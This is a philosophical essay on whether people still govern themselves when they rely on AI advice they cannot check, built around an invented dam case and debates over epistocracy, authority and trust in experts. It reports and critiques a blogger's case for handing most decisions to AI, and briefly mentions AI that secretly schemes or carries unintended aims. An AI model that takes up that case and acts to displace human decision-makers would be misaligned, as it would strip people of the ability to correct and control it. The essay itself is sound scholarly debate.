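# Human self-government when AI advisers far outthink the people they advise

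## What self-government is, and when advice cannot be checked

A person or a people is self-governing when they make the decisions that bind them, for their own reasons, and have the power to decide otherwise. Self-governing people still take advice. Patients ask doctors, ministers ask engineers, and courts hear expert witnesses. Those who ask still make the decision, and they usually have some way of telling good advice from bad, if only by consulting a second expert. But an artificial intelligence (AI) system may come to reason so much better than the people it advises that they can follow or refuse a recommendation but cannot tell whether it is sound. Whether a decision based on such advice is still theirs is a question for political philosophy, and the theory of knowledge, bioethics, economics and law also bear on it.

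### One person and a people

Philosophers usually discuss a single person's self-government under the name of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, to be autonomous is "to be a law to oneself", and most people want this because they want to be accountable for what they do. Anyone who acts has a kind of authority over her own action, since nobody else can make up her mind for her, but this authority is only the form of self-government. *Personal Autonomy* compares her to a political leader who holds office but has no real power. A person can likewise formally make a decision while something else determines what she does, so this authority is not enough for self-government.

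For a people, the difficulty starts earlier, because it is not obvious that a people decides anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines democracy as a method of group decision-making in which the participants are in some way equal at an essential stage, which leaves each citizen with a very small share in the result. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl consider the objection that people are autonomous when important features of their lives are up to them, whereas a voter merely has a say. They answer that citizens can be joint authors of their political affairs, just as two people who write a book together are both its authors although neither settles its contents alone. If Lovett and Zuehl are right, a people can govern itself even though no member controls the outcome. If the sceptics are right, citizens never had this autonomy to lose, but AI advice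 could still make their say meaningless.

### The water minister

An invented case helps show what the definition demands. An elected water minister is responsible for an old dam above an inhabited valley. By law, she must decide whether to raise the dam, resettle the valley's residents or do nothing. Raising the dam would be expensive and might not hold back the worst floods. Resettlement would break up villages where families have lived for generations, and doing nothing would leave those families exposed to floods. Her ministry has an AI adviser that has outperformed her own experts on such questions for years. It recommends resettlement. The ministry can see all of its reasoning, but no person can follow it.

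Self-government might require that people make the decision, that the decision reflect their aims, and that they could have decided otherwise. A decision can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. If the adviser could order the resettlement itself, without anyone's signature, the result might suit the voters perfectly, but neither they nor anyone they elected would have made the decision. If the minister signs, but the adviser has put more weight on saving public money than she or the voters would, she has made the decision but it does not serve their aims. And if she signs gladly, for aims she and the voters share, but her cabinet colleagues were ready to overrule any refusal, the valley would have been emptied even if she had refused.

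"Could have decided otherwise" is also ambiguous. The minister can legally refuse the advice, but she may have no defensible reason to. Her engineers may prefer to raise the dam, but the adviser has a better record than they do. If she refuses and the valley floods, she will have to explain why she overrode a better judge without a reason she could defend. Her right to refuse gives her little power if she always has good reason not to use it. Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome.

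People disagree about how much each requirement matters. Someone who cares mainly about results will give the most weight to people's aims, and will approve of an adviser that serves those aims better than the minister could. One objection is that a kind and competent guardian can serve people's aims perfectly and still be governing them.

### Principals, advisers and delegates

The principal is the person or body who holds the right to decide, and for whom others give advice or do tasks. An adviser recommends decisions but has no formal right to make them. A delegate has that right because the principal has handed it over, normally within limits and subject to recall. One person can hold more than one of these roles. The water minister is the AI adviser's principal and the voters' delegate. If she loses control of the adviser, the voters lose it too, because they control the ministry only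 through her.

Courts and legislatures already distinguish advisers from delegates. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes the ruling as allowing the program to inform sentences but not determine them, which makes it an adviser. A central bank is a delegate because it sets monetary policy itself, and legislators hold it to account through published minutes, testimony and appointments. Democracies also routinely delegate to courts and regulatory agencies. But an adviser whose recommendations are always followed differs from a delegate mainly in formal status.

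None of this makes reliance on experts suspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no one governs herself free of all influence. Judges have long turned to dictionaries and expert witnesses, and *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in Schneier on Security, cites this as a precedent for judges' use of AI. Senior officials have always had to hand work to fallible subordinates, as the lawyer Jordan Ascher observes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

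A person who follows someone else's advice still acts on her own judgment that she should follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about anyone who forms an intention. But this doesn't show that reliance can never end self-government, because it is equally true of someone who obeys every order she hears. Ordinary reliance is harmless for another reason, most plausibly because of the powers the person advised keeps. A minister who consults a human engineer sets the question and the aims. She can ask another engineer, see whether the dams he designed are still standing, and replace him. She may not understand the hydraulics, but many other people do, and some of them would object if he got it wrong.

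The water minister has lost that last protection. There was always a capability gap between her and any engineer, meaning a difference in how well the adviser and the principal can reason about the matter at hand. Now there is also a gap between her adviser and everyone else she might ask.

### Officials who already use AI advice

Governments have begun to use AI to draft documents and make decisions. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini, a large language model (a system trained on a vast amount of text to generate text). The report drew on internal records and interviews with six staff members. One attendee at a December 2025 demonstration recalled the presenter telling staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft rule should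 take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. One employee got the impression that the staff's job would be to proofread.

This is better evidence of what the department intends than of what it does. The sample document at the demonstration seemed to lack the text of a regulation, and two federal technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading the way. But a staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had earlier proposed a larger plan to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The expected surge in filings had not appeared when Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law,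 reviewed the plan's progress. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes such plans, describes a related tool called SweetREX that could draft both proposed and final rules, leaving the agency to decide whether a human must approve them.

Agencies' use of AI to read public comments is more settled. An agency that proposes a rule must respond to the significant comments it receives, which can number in the thousands. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese sees this as a continuation of older practice. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, he recalls contractors who photocopied comments,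 cut them out and sorted the clippings by hand.

In the United Arab Emirates, AI advises ministers directly. The government said in 2025 that an AI system would become an "advisory member" of its Cabinet from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*). In September 2026, the Cabinet launched 32 AI advisers, which assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item on its agenda and recommend what to do. At the same meeting, it approved an AI-supported system for issuing Cabinet decisions (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*). That announcement does not give a figure for how often ministers reject a recommendation. These ministers do not answer to an electorate, so the case is relevant to how decision-makers use AI advice,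 but only indirectly to how a people governs itself.

None of these officials clearly faces the water minister's problem. Mike Horton, formerly the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer, likened the Gemini plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. He was complaining about an adviser that reasons worse than the officials it advises, but they may be unable to check even that adviser's work.

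### Why a principal may be unable to check advice

Advice is uncheckable when the people receiving it cannot establish whether it is sound with the time and means they have. An agency with forty lawyers and a year may therefore be able to check a draft that an agency with four lawyers and a week cannot. The obstacle may be secrecy, a lack of tools for reading the adviser's reasoning, the volume or speed of the advice, or reasoning that people could not follow even if they could see all of it.

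COMPAS is a plain case of secrecy. It is a simple statistical model that a competent statistician could examine, but its developer claimed trade secret protection. The Wisconsin court, as Rost recounts, could not compel disclosure and settled for written warnings to judges. Disclosure would be enough to check the model without better tools, and the obstacles to it are legal and commercial.

Officials can also keep their AI adviser secret. The administrative-law scholar Bridget Dooling makes this argument about rulemaking in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). To challenge a rule because an agency misused AI, a litigant has to know that AI wrote it. Agencies do not disclose when AI wrote a particular rule, and AI-written text can pass unnoticed. The presumption of regularity, by which courts assume that officials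 did their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise, makes such a challenge even harder. Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help, but holds that "policy decisions are human terrain". If AI text is as hard to detect as she thinks, a duty to disclose would help the public more than detection software.

Opacity means that people cannot inspect the reasoning. Secrecy is one cause, and a lack of tools for reading the reasoning is another. A computer scientist told Lee that it is generally not possible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Their advice can still be checkable. If an AI tool labels a letter as opposing a rule, nobody may be able to say what in the letter produced the label, but any clerk can read the letter and see whether the label is right. Opacity becomes a problem when people cannot test the answer on its own, or when the law requires the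 reasoning as well as the answer. American courts look for a rational connection between the evidence, an agency's reasoning and its decision. Lauren McFerran, who directs the AFL-CIO's technology institute, warned in Government Executive that a "black box" may leave courts unable to find one. Rost treats this kind of opacity as an engineering problem that research into the inner workings of AI models may solve, and better tools are the right remedy for it.

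People cannot check advice that comes in too great a volume or too fast, even when they can see and understand every sentence. Ascher writes that oversight means little if staff receive more text than they can evaluate, so agencies should set the pace of their AI use by how much people can review. The Transportation Department was planning drafts produced in 20 minutes after a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. By Ascher's test, verification is impracticable when it takes about as much effort as doing the analysis from scratch, or more. For example, a lawyer can readily confirm that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but confirming that it is consistent with all relevant precedent is close to doing the research again.

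Tools offer some help here. Ascher suggests that agencies run a model on the comments from past rulemakings and compare its summaries with their own, or check new summaries against a sample of comments that staff have picked out as significant. Such tests show how often the model errs, but not whether it missed the one comment that will lead a court to strike down the rule. A second AI system could read everything, but the agency would then have to trust that system. More staff, more time or fewer drafts would solve the problem more reliably.

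Ascher's larger worry is rubber-stamping, or approving a recommendation without an independent basis for rejecting it. Ascher proposes managing language models as good agencies manage junior employees, with clear instructions and attentive review. That is sensible as long as reviewers could have done the work themselves, given enough time. It helps the water minister very little, because no one at her ministry could have done her adviser's work, however long they had.

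The minister's problem is incomprehensibility, which means that people could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it. Rost contrasts this with a judge's 200-page opinion, which is hard to read but which a diligent reader can understand. One can test for incomprehensibility by imagining that people have complete disclosure, perfect instruments and unlimited time. If they still cannot follow the reasoning, no tool for reading it will help. A tool might produce a simpler account that the minister could follow, but she could not establish that it matches the reasoning behind the recommendation.

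People can often confirm an answer they could never have found. Even if no one in the room can find the prime factors of a very large number, anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. Rost is therefore too quick to expect that any system far beyond human ability will normally be incomprehensible. He argues that such a system would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people can follow. A capability gap makes incomprehensible advice possible, but whether a particular piece of advice is incomprehensible depends on the problem. In the valley case, the recommendation depends on how a river will behave and how displaced families will fare over several decades, and the minister has no short calculation that could confirm it.

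## Whether deciding better gives a right to decide

The water minister's adviser judges dams and displaced families better than she does. A short argument leads from there to the conclusion that it should make the decision itself:

1. Some decider would make public decisions better than the people and their representatives do.
2. Whoever would make public decisions best should make them.
3. So that decider should rule.

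The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises. For most of the argument's history, critics could attack the first premise because every candidate for ruler had human failings. That is harder when the candidate is a superhuman adviser, so critics have to rely more on attacking the second.

### From Plato's guardians to Brennan's voters

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a badly governed city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. He would give the helm to guardians, philosophers who take charge at about fifty after decades of training. They may have no private property or private families, so that they gain little from office. Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) repeats the ancient comparison with medicine, where nobody would choose a life-and-death treatment by vote. Estlund adds that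 Socrates, Plato's teacher, thought the wise had a special claim to rule and avoided authoritarianism only because he denied that anyone was wise enough.

Rule by the wise is now usually called epistocracy, which is Estlund's term. John Stuart Mill proposed a mild form in the nineteenth century, in which nearly everyone votes but the better educated get more votes. The philosopher Jason Brennan makes the best-known recent case for epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that people have a right not to lose their lives, liberty or property through decisions that others make incompetently or in bad faith. In his view, an ignorant electorate wrongs everyone it governs, just as a jury that ignores the evidence wrongs the defendant. His remedies include exams for voters and extra votes for the well informed.

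Brennan's principle sets a minimum standard, and a people could meet it even if a machine would do better. The case for rule by AI therefore needs the more demanding second premise, unless public problems become so hard or move so fast that no group of people is competent to handle them.

### The case for handing off to AI

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided they examine moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. This is a case for handoff, the deliberate transfer of important decisions from people to AI, though the blogger would also welcome a gradual transfer with no single moment of choice.

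One reason to let AIs decide is that they could be more virtuous than people. Evolution doesn't select for morality as such and gave people only limited compassion and honesty, whereas developers can aim for these qualities directly. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current AI models are already kinder and more reflective than people, and would prefer the decisions of Anthropic's model Claude to those of most presidents if it were coherent enough for the job. Another reason is competence, since future governments may have to divide up resources in space or stop small groups from threatening whole civilisations. The last is speed, because some threats may need a faster response than any person could give.

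People could instead stay in charge and let AI advise them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a novice who could veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve his play. People would also refuse the advice that mattered most, because they adopt the moral reforms they object to least. If an AI adviser called for drastic action to relieve the suffering of wild animals, they would probably ignore it.

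Bentham's Bulldog does not propose handing power to AI systems today, and first wants strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming. The systems should also be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, stable in their preferences and vastly more intelligent than people. They should have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and people should first spend a period making the big decisions in consultation with AI. An early handoff should ideally be reversible through some legal process, comparable to a constitutional convention.

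Bentham's Bulldog also responds to the objection that handoff would disenfranchise humanity. Nearly all future minds may be digital, and a world run by humans might deny most of them any say. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI directed the use of everything beyond it. Political participation may also be valuable only for its results. Few people object that children cannot vote, and nobody thinks cancer researchers need democratic input from people who know nothing about cancer. Even if participation matters in itself, Bentham's Bulldog expects handoff to benefit at least billions of beings for every human who loses a vote.

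That last figure depends on digital minds being able to fare well or badly, existing in enormous numbers and doing better under AI rule. Someone who doubts any of this can discard the figure and still accept the argument from better decisions.

### Whether anyone could be wise and good enough

The political scientist Robert Dahl attacked the first premise in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardians would need to understand what is good for the community, have the virtue to pursue it and know the technical means of achieving it. Dahl doubted that any group could have all three and keep them once in power. He also observed that decisions that seem technical usually involve value judgments, such as how much risk to run for how much gain, and that experts have no special standing on those.

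A superhuman adviser has the technical knowledge by definition, and it may also lack some of the usual vices. Lechterman notes in *The Perfect Politician* that automated politicians would not get tired and would be hard to bribe.

But somebody trains and runs the system. A commenter on the handoff essay, published by the research organisation Forethought, objected that a company could make an AI virtuous to encourage a handoff and then seize control of it, because the company "literally" has the keys to its mind. One reply was that an AI under a corporation's sway would presumably not be virtuous, so the argument would not apply to it. This reply saves the argument by limiting it to AIs that are virtuous and free of such control, but someone would still have to establish that an AI meets those conditions and make sure it continues to meet them. Dahl's worry about corruption therefore still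 applies, now to the people who train and run the system as well as to the ruler.

An adviser's moral knowledge is harder to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, but also expects a capable system to hold some moral views that people do not. Suppose the water minister's adviser concludes that a family's attachment to its ancestral valley has no moral importance. That could be a moral discovery or a fault in its training, and the philosophers would have only their own moral judgment to decide which. Bentham's Bulldog says people could find out whether an AI's considered values were objectively right by asking it, once they had some assurance of its philosophical aptitude, but this method depends on how good that assurance is.

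The first premise is therefore believable where events show who was right, as with floods and budgets. It is much less secure where the decision requires weighing one good against another. Mill grants that the wiser of two people has a claim to greater weight, but says "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is". Dahl could doubt that a true guardian would ever exist, but with a superhuman adviser the more pressing doubt is whether people would recognise one.

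### Experts and bosses

Estlund grants the first premise, at least for the sake of argument, and rejects the second. He calls the step from "she would rule better" to "she may rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and would reply to someone who claims power because they know best, "You might be right, but who made you boss?" A surgeon knows more than her patient about what he needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent.

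He distinguishes two things that a ruler needs, authority and legitimacy, and better judgment does not by itself provide either. Authority is the power to give people a moral duty by commanding them, and legitimacy is moral permission to enforce the command. If the government orders the valley's families to leave, authority determines whether they have a duty to go, and legitimacy determines whether the police may remove them.

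Estlund's positive requirement is that a government may coerce people only if it has a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Unqualified objections don't count, so a man who opposes votes for women because he believes women are inferior cannot defeat the case for universal suffrage. But a point of view can be qualified and still be wrong. Estlund writes that even if the pope had a direct line to God's will, it would not follow that the state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Claims to superior political wisdom fail in the same way, because any group's claim to be the experts will be unacceptable to some qualified point of view.

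A qualified person might also deny that majority rule produces good decisions, and Estlund accepts that majority rule needs a justification too. But he argues that rule by the wise needs a further one, because it puts some people formally and permanently under certain others, while the losers of one vote can win the next. Fairness alone doesn't justify democracy in his view, since tossing a coin would also be fair. Democracy must also do better than chance and be the most accurate method that all qualified points of view can accept. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer must respect the verdict of a properly run trial even if the jury got it wrong, but he would have little reason to if juries decided at random.

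It is unclear how well this works against an AI ruler. According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), the standard objections to epistocracy are that people will reasonably disagree about who is wiser, and that the wiser group may have biases, even unintended ones, that spoil its decisions. Lechterman thinks nobody would doubt the intellectual superiority of the AI ruler he imagines. If a system had predicted floods better than every engineer for twenty years, someone who denied its skill at this might no longer hold a qualified view. But they could still deny that it should decide what a village is worth, because correct forecasts don't settle that. The worry about bias also remains. An AI system does not belong to a social class, but its training could give it a bias that nobody has noticed, and people who cannot follow its reasoning have few ways to detect it.

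Other critics attack the acceptability requirement itself. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reports doubts about whether there is a principled line between qualified and unqualified views, and about whether the requirement rules out every form of epistocracy. Hall uses another part of Estlund's theory against him in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*. Estlund holds that if refusing consent to an authority would be wrong, the authority can bind people as though they had consented. Hall argues that this would bind them to the procedures that best solve the moral problems at stake, which need not be democratic. An AI much more accurate than any parliament would be an obvious candidate. To rule it out, Estlund has to rely on the acceptability requirement, so his case depends on whether that requirement is sound.

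Brennan denies that he commits the fallacy. In a passage that the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes, he describes it as thinking that expertise is sufficient reason to hold power over others. He claims only that incompetence is a reason to keep people from exercising such power. This is a good answer when the aim is to exclude the worst-informed voters and leave power with the rest, but it does less to justify giving power to an AI. Even if the water minister is not competent to decide about the valley, we would need a further argument to show that anyone must obey the machine.

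### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. He answers that authority is justified by what it does for the people who obey it, a view he calls the service conception. Its central principle, the normal justification thesis, is that someone has authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons you already have by following her directives than by working out those reasons yourself. Parents who live below a dam, for example, already have reason to protect their children from floods. If following a warden's evacuation orders would let them do this better than relying on their own guesses about the river, they should treat the orders as binding rather than reconsider each one.

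There are two further conditions, which Kirby calls dependence and independence in *The Service Conception*. Dependence requires directives to rest on reasons that apply to the people who receive them. Independence requires that deciding the matter well be more important than deciding it for oneself.

Human governments pass Raz's test only on some subjects and for some people. In his own example, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, because she knows more about them than the officials do. A superhuman adviser might know more than everyone, and on many subjects it could pass the test for the whole population without being elected or appointed. Taken alone, then, the normal justification thesis supports rule by AI more strongly than rule by most parliaments. Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the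 thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. The dam case supports him. A hydrologist may understand the river better than the water minister does, but the minister's decision binds the public because only she was elected.

Viehoff argues that, even on the service argument's own terms, following an expert helps people only if they can identify the expert more reliably than they can judge the matter themselves. Suppose a citizen judges correctly 60% of the time and has two advisers, one who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 20% of the time. If she cannot tell them apart and obeys one at random, she will be right 55% of the time, which is worse than relying on herself. Kirby asks whether Raz's theory needs a related condition, that people reliably believe the authority passes the other tests. If it does, an AI system whose superiority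 nobody can establish has no authority over anyone, however good it is.

A political authority must also be the same for nearly everyone, because laws about property or defence work only if most people follow the same ones. So most citizens would have to identify the same expert. Viehoff thinks they can often do this for technical skill, since a person who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. But to judge someone's record on moral questions, people can rely only on their own considered moral views, which differ in a free society. Each citizen may therefore find a guide with better moral judgment than her own, but different citizens will find different guides.

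Children benefit from obeying their parents without knowing why the parents deserve it, and citizens might obey an expert in the same way. Viehoff doubts that this would last in politics. If people obey whoever has a recognized mark of expertise, those who want power will acquire the mark without the expertise, and usually no outsider can correct the practice. A certificate that an AI system is "aligned" could become such a mark, and companies would have strong reasons to obtain one cheaply.

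AI might also make agreement harder, if citizens chose advisers that suited their own values and then disagreed about which adviser to follow. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require leading models from several companies to agree on a plan. That would guard against one company's bias, but not against a bias that all the models shared. One reader warned in a critique posted at Forethought that systems trained on similar data may share blind spots.

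### Public decisions that people should make for themselves

Under Raz's independence condition, even a perfect expert has no authority over some decisions. The usual examples are private decisions. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women do, but women have good reason to choose their own.

The worth of some public decisions also depends partly on who makes them. A nation's apology for a past crime means little unless the nation itself decided to make it. Adopting a constitution and choosing whom to honour with a public memorial are plausible cases too. The exemption may also cover choices between good ways of living together when none is clearly best, such as whether to work less and earn less. A people loses little by making these choices itself, since there may be no better answer for an expert to find. Hardly anyone has the same interest in personally deciding drug doses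 or a bridge's load limit.

The exemption is harder to apply to voting than to private life because voters decide for other people as well as for themselves. A woman who marries unwisely mostly hurts herself, while an unwise majority also hurts the minority, along with children and foreigners who had no vote. The exemption is therefore strongest when the people who decide also bear the risk. If the valley's adults understood the danger and chose to stay, their choice would be close to a private one, although they would be choosing for their children too. It would not be close to a private choice if the minister kept them there because voters elsewhere liked the scenery. The exemption also covers only part of the dam decision. People may have good reason to decide for themselves how much danger their way of life is worth, but they have no similar reason to estimate the danger themselves.

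### What people lose under a good despot

Mill thought that self-government would be worth having even if somebody else could govern better. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagines a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who manages all the affairs of a passive people. He argues that few people take the trouble to think hard when their thinking will have no effect, so the despot's subjects would stop thinking about public affairs and in time stop caring about them. Serving on juries and in local offices has the opposite effect, he thought, because it makes people consider interests besides their own.

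Mill also considers a despot who allows a free press and open debate. Sooner or later public opinion will turn against him. He must then either give way, and so stop being a despot, or suppress his opponents or live with a permanent quarrel. Handoff leads to the same choice. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to decide because people would refuse its most important moral advice. An AI government would then have to respect their refusal, and give up much of the benefit, or rule against the public's will.

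An instrumentalist, who judges a form of government by its results, can reply that its effect on people's faculties is one of those results. If people grow passive under AI rule, that harm has to be weighed against the gains. A wise ruler would also recognize the harm and could leave people plenty to run for themselves. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that if disenfranchisement is bad, an AI with better moral reasoning than ours would know it. Besides, most citizens vote only once every few years, which probably doesn't exercise their minds very much.

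I think the instrumentalist is right that this is a cost to be weighed.

But the harm may be greater than it looks, because it also weakens the safeguards on handoff. People who had stopped thinking about public affairs would struggle to use the legal process that Bentham's Bulldog hopes would let them take power back. If professionals lose the skills they leave to AI, citizens could lose the skill of governing in the same way. The ruler could also take back any tasks it had left to them.

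### Equality among citizens

Another defence of democracy appeals to equality. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that citizens must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. He says everyone's judgment about justice leans towards their own interests and experience, so a group that rules because of its supposedly better judgment cannot show the others that it is treating them equally. Niko Kolodny argues in "Rule Over None II" (2014) that people have a complaint against being someone else's inferior, and that an equal opportunity to influence political decisions helps to answer it. Viehoff suggests that if equal procedures help to give officials their authority, keeping them may generally matter more than making decisions more reliable.

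The instrumentalist can again treat hierarchy as another bad result. Lechterman raises the more awkward possibility that the argument from equality does not apply to AI at all. The AI ruler he imagines is not a person and does not live among its subjects or collect privileges from them. It could leave all citizens equal to one another because it would rule them all alike.

This is persuasive only if no human controls the ruler. If some people own the system, or can retrain it or give it private instructions, they stand above everyone else just as an aristocracy would. AI rule could in principle satisfy the equality argument, but only with far stronger guarantees against such control than the developer's promise.

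Bentham's Bulldog also proposes bringing about handoff by giving political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions. This is an argument from equality. If digital minds have interests that matter as ours do, they may have a claim to a vote whether or not they are wise, and humans would be in the minority. But the argument requires knowing which systems have such interests and whether they vote independently. A commenter at Forethought predicted that powerful people would rapidly create digital minds to vote for whatever suited them.

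Lechterman notes that even if AI rule created no inequality, people might feel alienated from a society they did not make. They would lose the joint authorship that Lovett and Zuehl think citizens can have. Lechterman admits that it is unclear how much this loss matters, and that many people might accept it in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

### How much worse the results could be

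If self-government is valuable apart from its results, people may keep it even when someone else would decide better, but views differ on how much better. For Lechterman's consistent instrumentalist, handing over power would become a moral obligation once AI reliably governed better. In Estlund's theory, rule by the wise is illegitimate, however good its results, if qualified points of view can reject it. Even so, he requires democracy to do better than chance, and in a later paper Estlund (2019) asks how robust the requirement of democracy is in the face of alternatives. Most people probably fall somewhere in between and would accept worse roads, but not famine, in order to choose their own government.

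A problem with the in-between view is that people seem to lose more by deciding for themselves as the capability gap widens, while the value of self-government stays roughly the same. At some point the loss should outweigh that value.

That reasoning overstates the harm of self-government, because people who keep the decision can still take the advice. The net harm is the harm done when they refuse sound advice, minus the harm they avoid when they refuse bad advice. Suppose the water minister receives 100 recommendations and refuses five. Four were sound, and refusing each one leads to ten deaths, but the fifth was a serious error that would have killed 100 people. Her refusals save 60 lives overall. Now suppose she receives 1,000 recommendations, only one of which is a serious error, and refuses 50, including that one. Her refusals save 100 lives but lead to 490 deaths.

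These figures are invented, but they illustrate what determines how much people lose by keeping a veto. A better adviser makes each refusal harder to justify by its results, and a minister who cannot check the advice will be bad at picking out the errors. A novice's veto is useless to Carlsen because everyone agrees on what winning is and nobody doubts that he is trying to win, whereas an AI adviser's aims may be wrong. The size of the errors also matters, since a veto that people use badly could still be worth keeping if it prevents one disaster that they could never undo.

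Bentham's Bulldog has two answers left. The first is speed, because no minister can usefully review an order to open the floodgates when the water is already rising. That is a good reason to let a system act alone in emergencies, under rules people set in advance, but it does not apply to decisions that can wait a week, such as resettling the valley. The second is that much of the harm from refusing moral advice would fall on animals, digital minds and others who have no say. This objection is stronger, and it applies to existing democracies too. People can reasonably give up some of their own wealth, and even some of their own safety, to keep decisions in their hands, but they have a much weaker claim to impose such losses on others, and no claim to risk a catastrophe that would leave nobody to govern.

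## When it is rational to believe an adviser one cannot check

Even if the water minister keeps the right to refuse advice, she may not know how far to believe it. Most people are in her position about most things. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believes relativity physics is correct, and suspects he could never get the evidence for it because he lacks the mathematical ability.

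Hardwig thinks it can be rational to believe an expert one cannot check, because a layman can have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. He knows that she has done the necessary research, even if he couldn't follow it. Hardwig argues that he should then usually believe what she says because she says it, and concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because even if the layman raises objections, only someone with her training can judge whether they are any good.

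A layman may still refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test one another's arguments and will discover anyone who is biased. He also describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment, and suggests that perhaps only the group knows the result. But each part of the work had at least one physicist who understood it. Nobody understands the adviser's case for resettling the valley, so the minister has no community of experts to rely on. Her reasons for believing the advice have to come from what she can learn about the adviser.

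### Choosing an expert without being one

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate them, including credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He had human experts in mind, and some of this evidence is much weaker when the expert is an AI system.

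An expert's argument consists largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot judge. The novice can still notice when one expert in a debate answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Such replies are an even worse guide when they come from a language model, which can answer any objection fluently in seconds, whether or not the answer is right.

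Agreement among experts is useful evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and shows with Bayes' rule that their agreement adds nothing. A second expert's agreement supports a claim only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose two advisers are each right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and they give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are right 99.7% of the time, but if one merely repeats the other, they are still right only 95% of the time. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right about people, a second copy of the same AI model is close to a pure follower of the first.

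Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman points out that they ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them. Examiners can test an AI system on questions they can answer themselves, but its advice matters most on questions they can't answer.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The minister can find out who built her adviser and whether they would profit from resettlement. But if the system picked up an unintended aim in training, there would be no payments for her to trace.

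Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Track records work equally well for judging AI advisers. A minister can compare years of flood forecasts with what the river did, without understanding how the adviser made them. She has much less evidence when the question is how displaced families will fare over thirty years.

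### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

If an adviser's track record convinces someone that it is the better judge, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. One answer is preemption, in which the adviser's verdict replaces her own reasons instead of being weighed with them. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends this for anyone who conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out herself. She remains aware of the replaced reasons, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that he is in a hurry but doesn't weigh his hurry against the law. Zagzebski allows that even a GPS can be authoritative in this way, although trust between people adds something that a GPS lacks.

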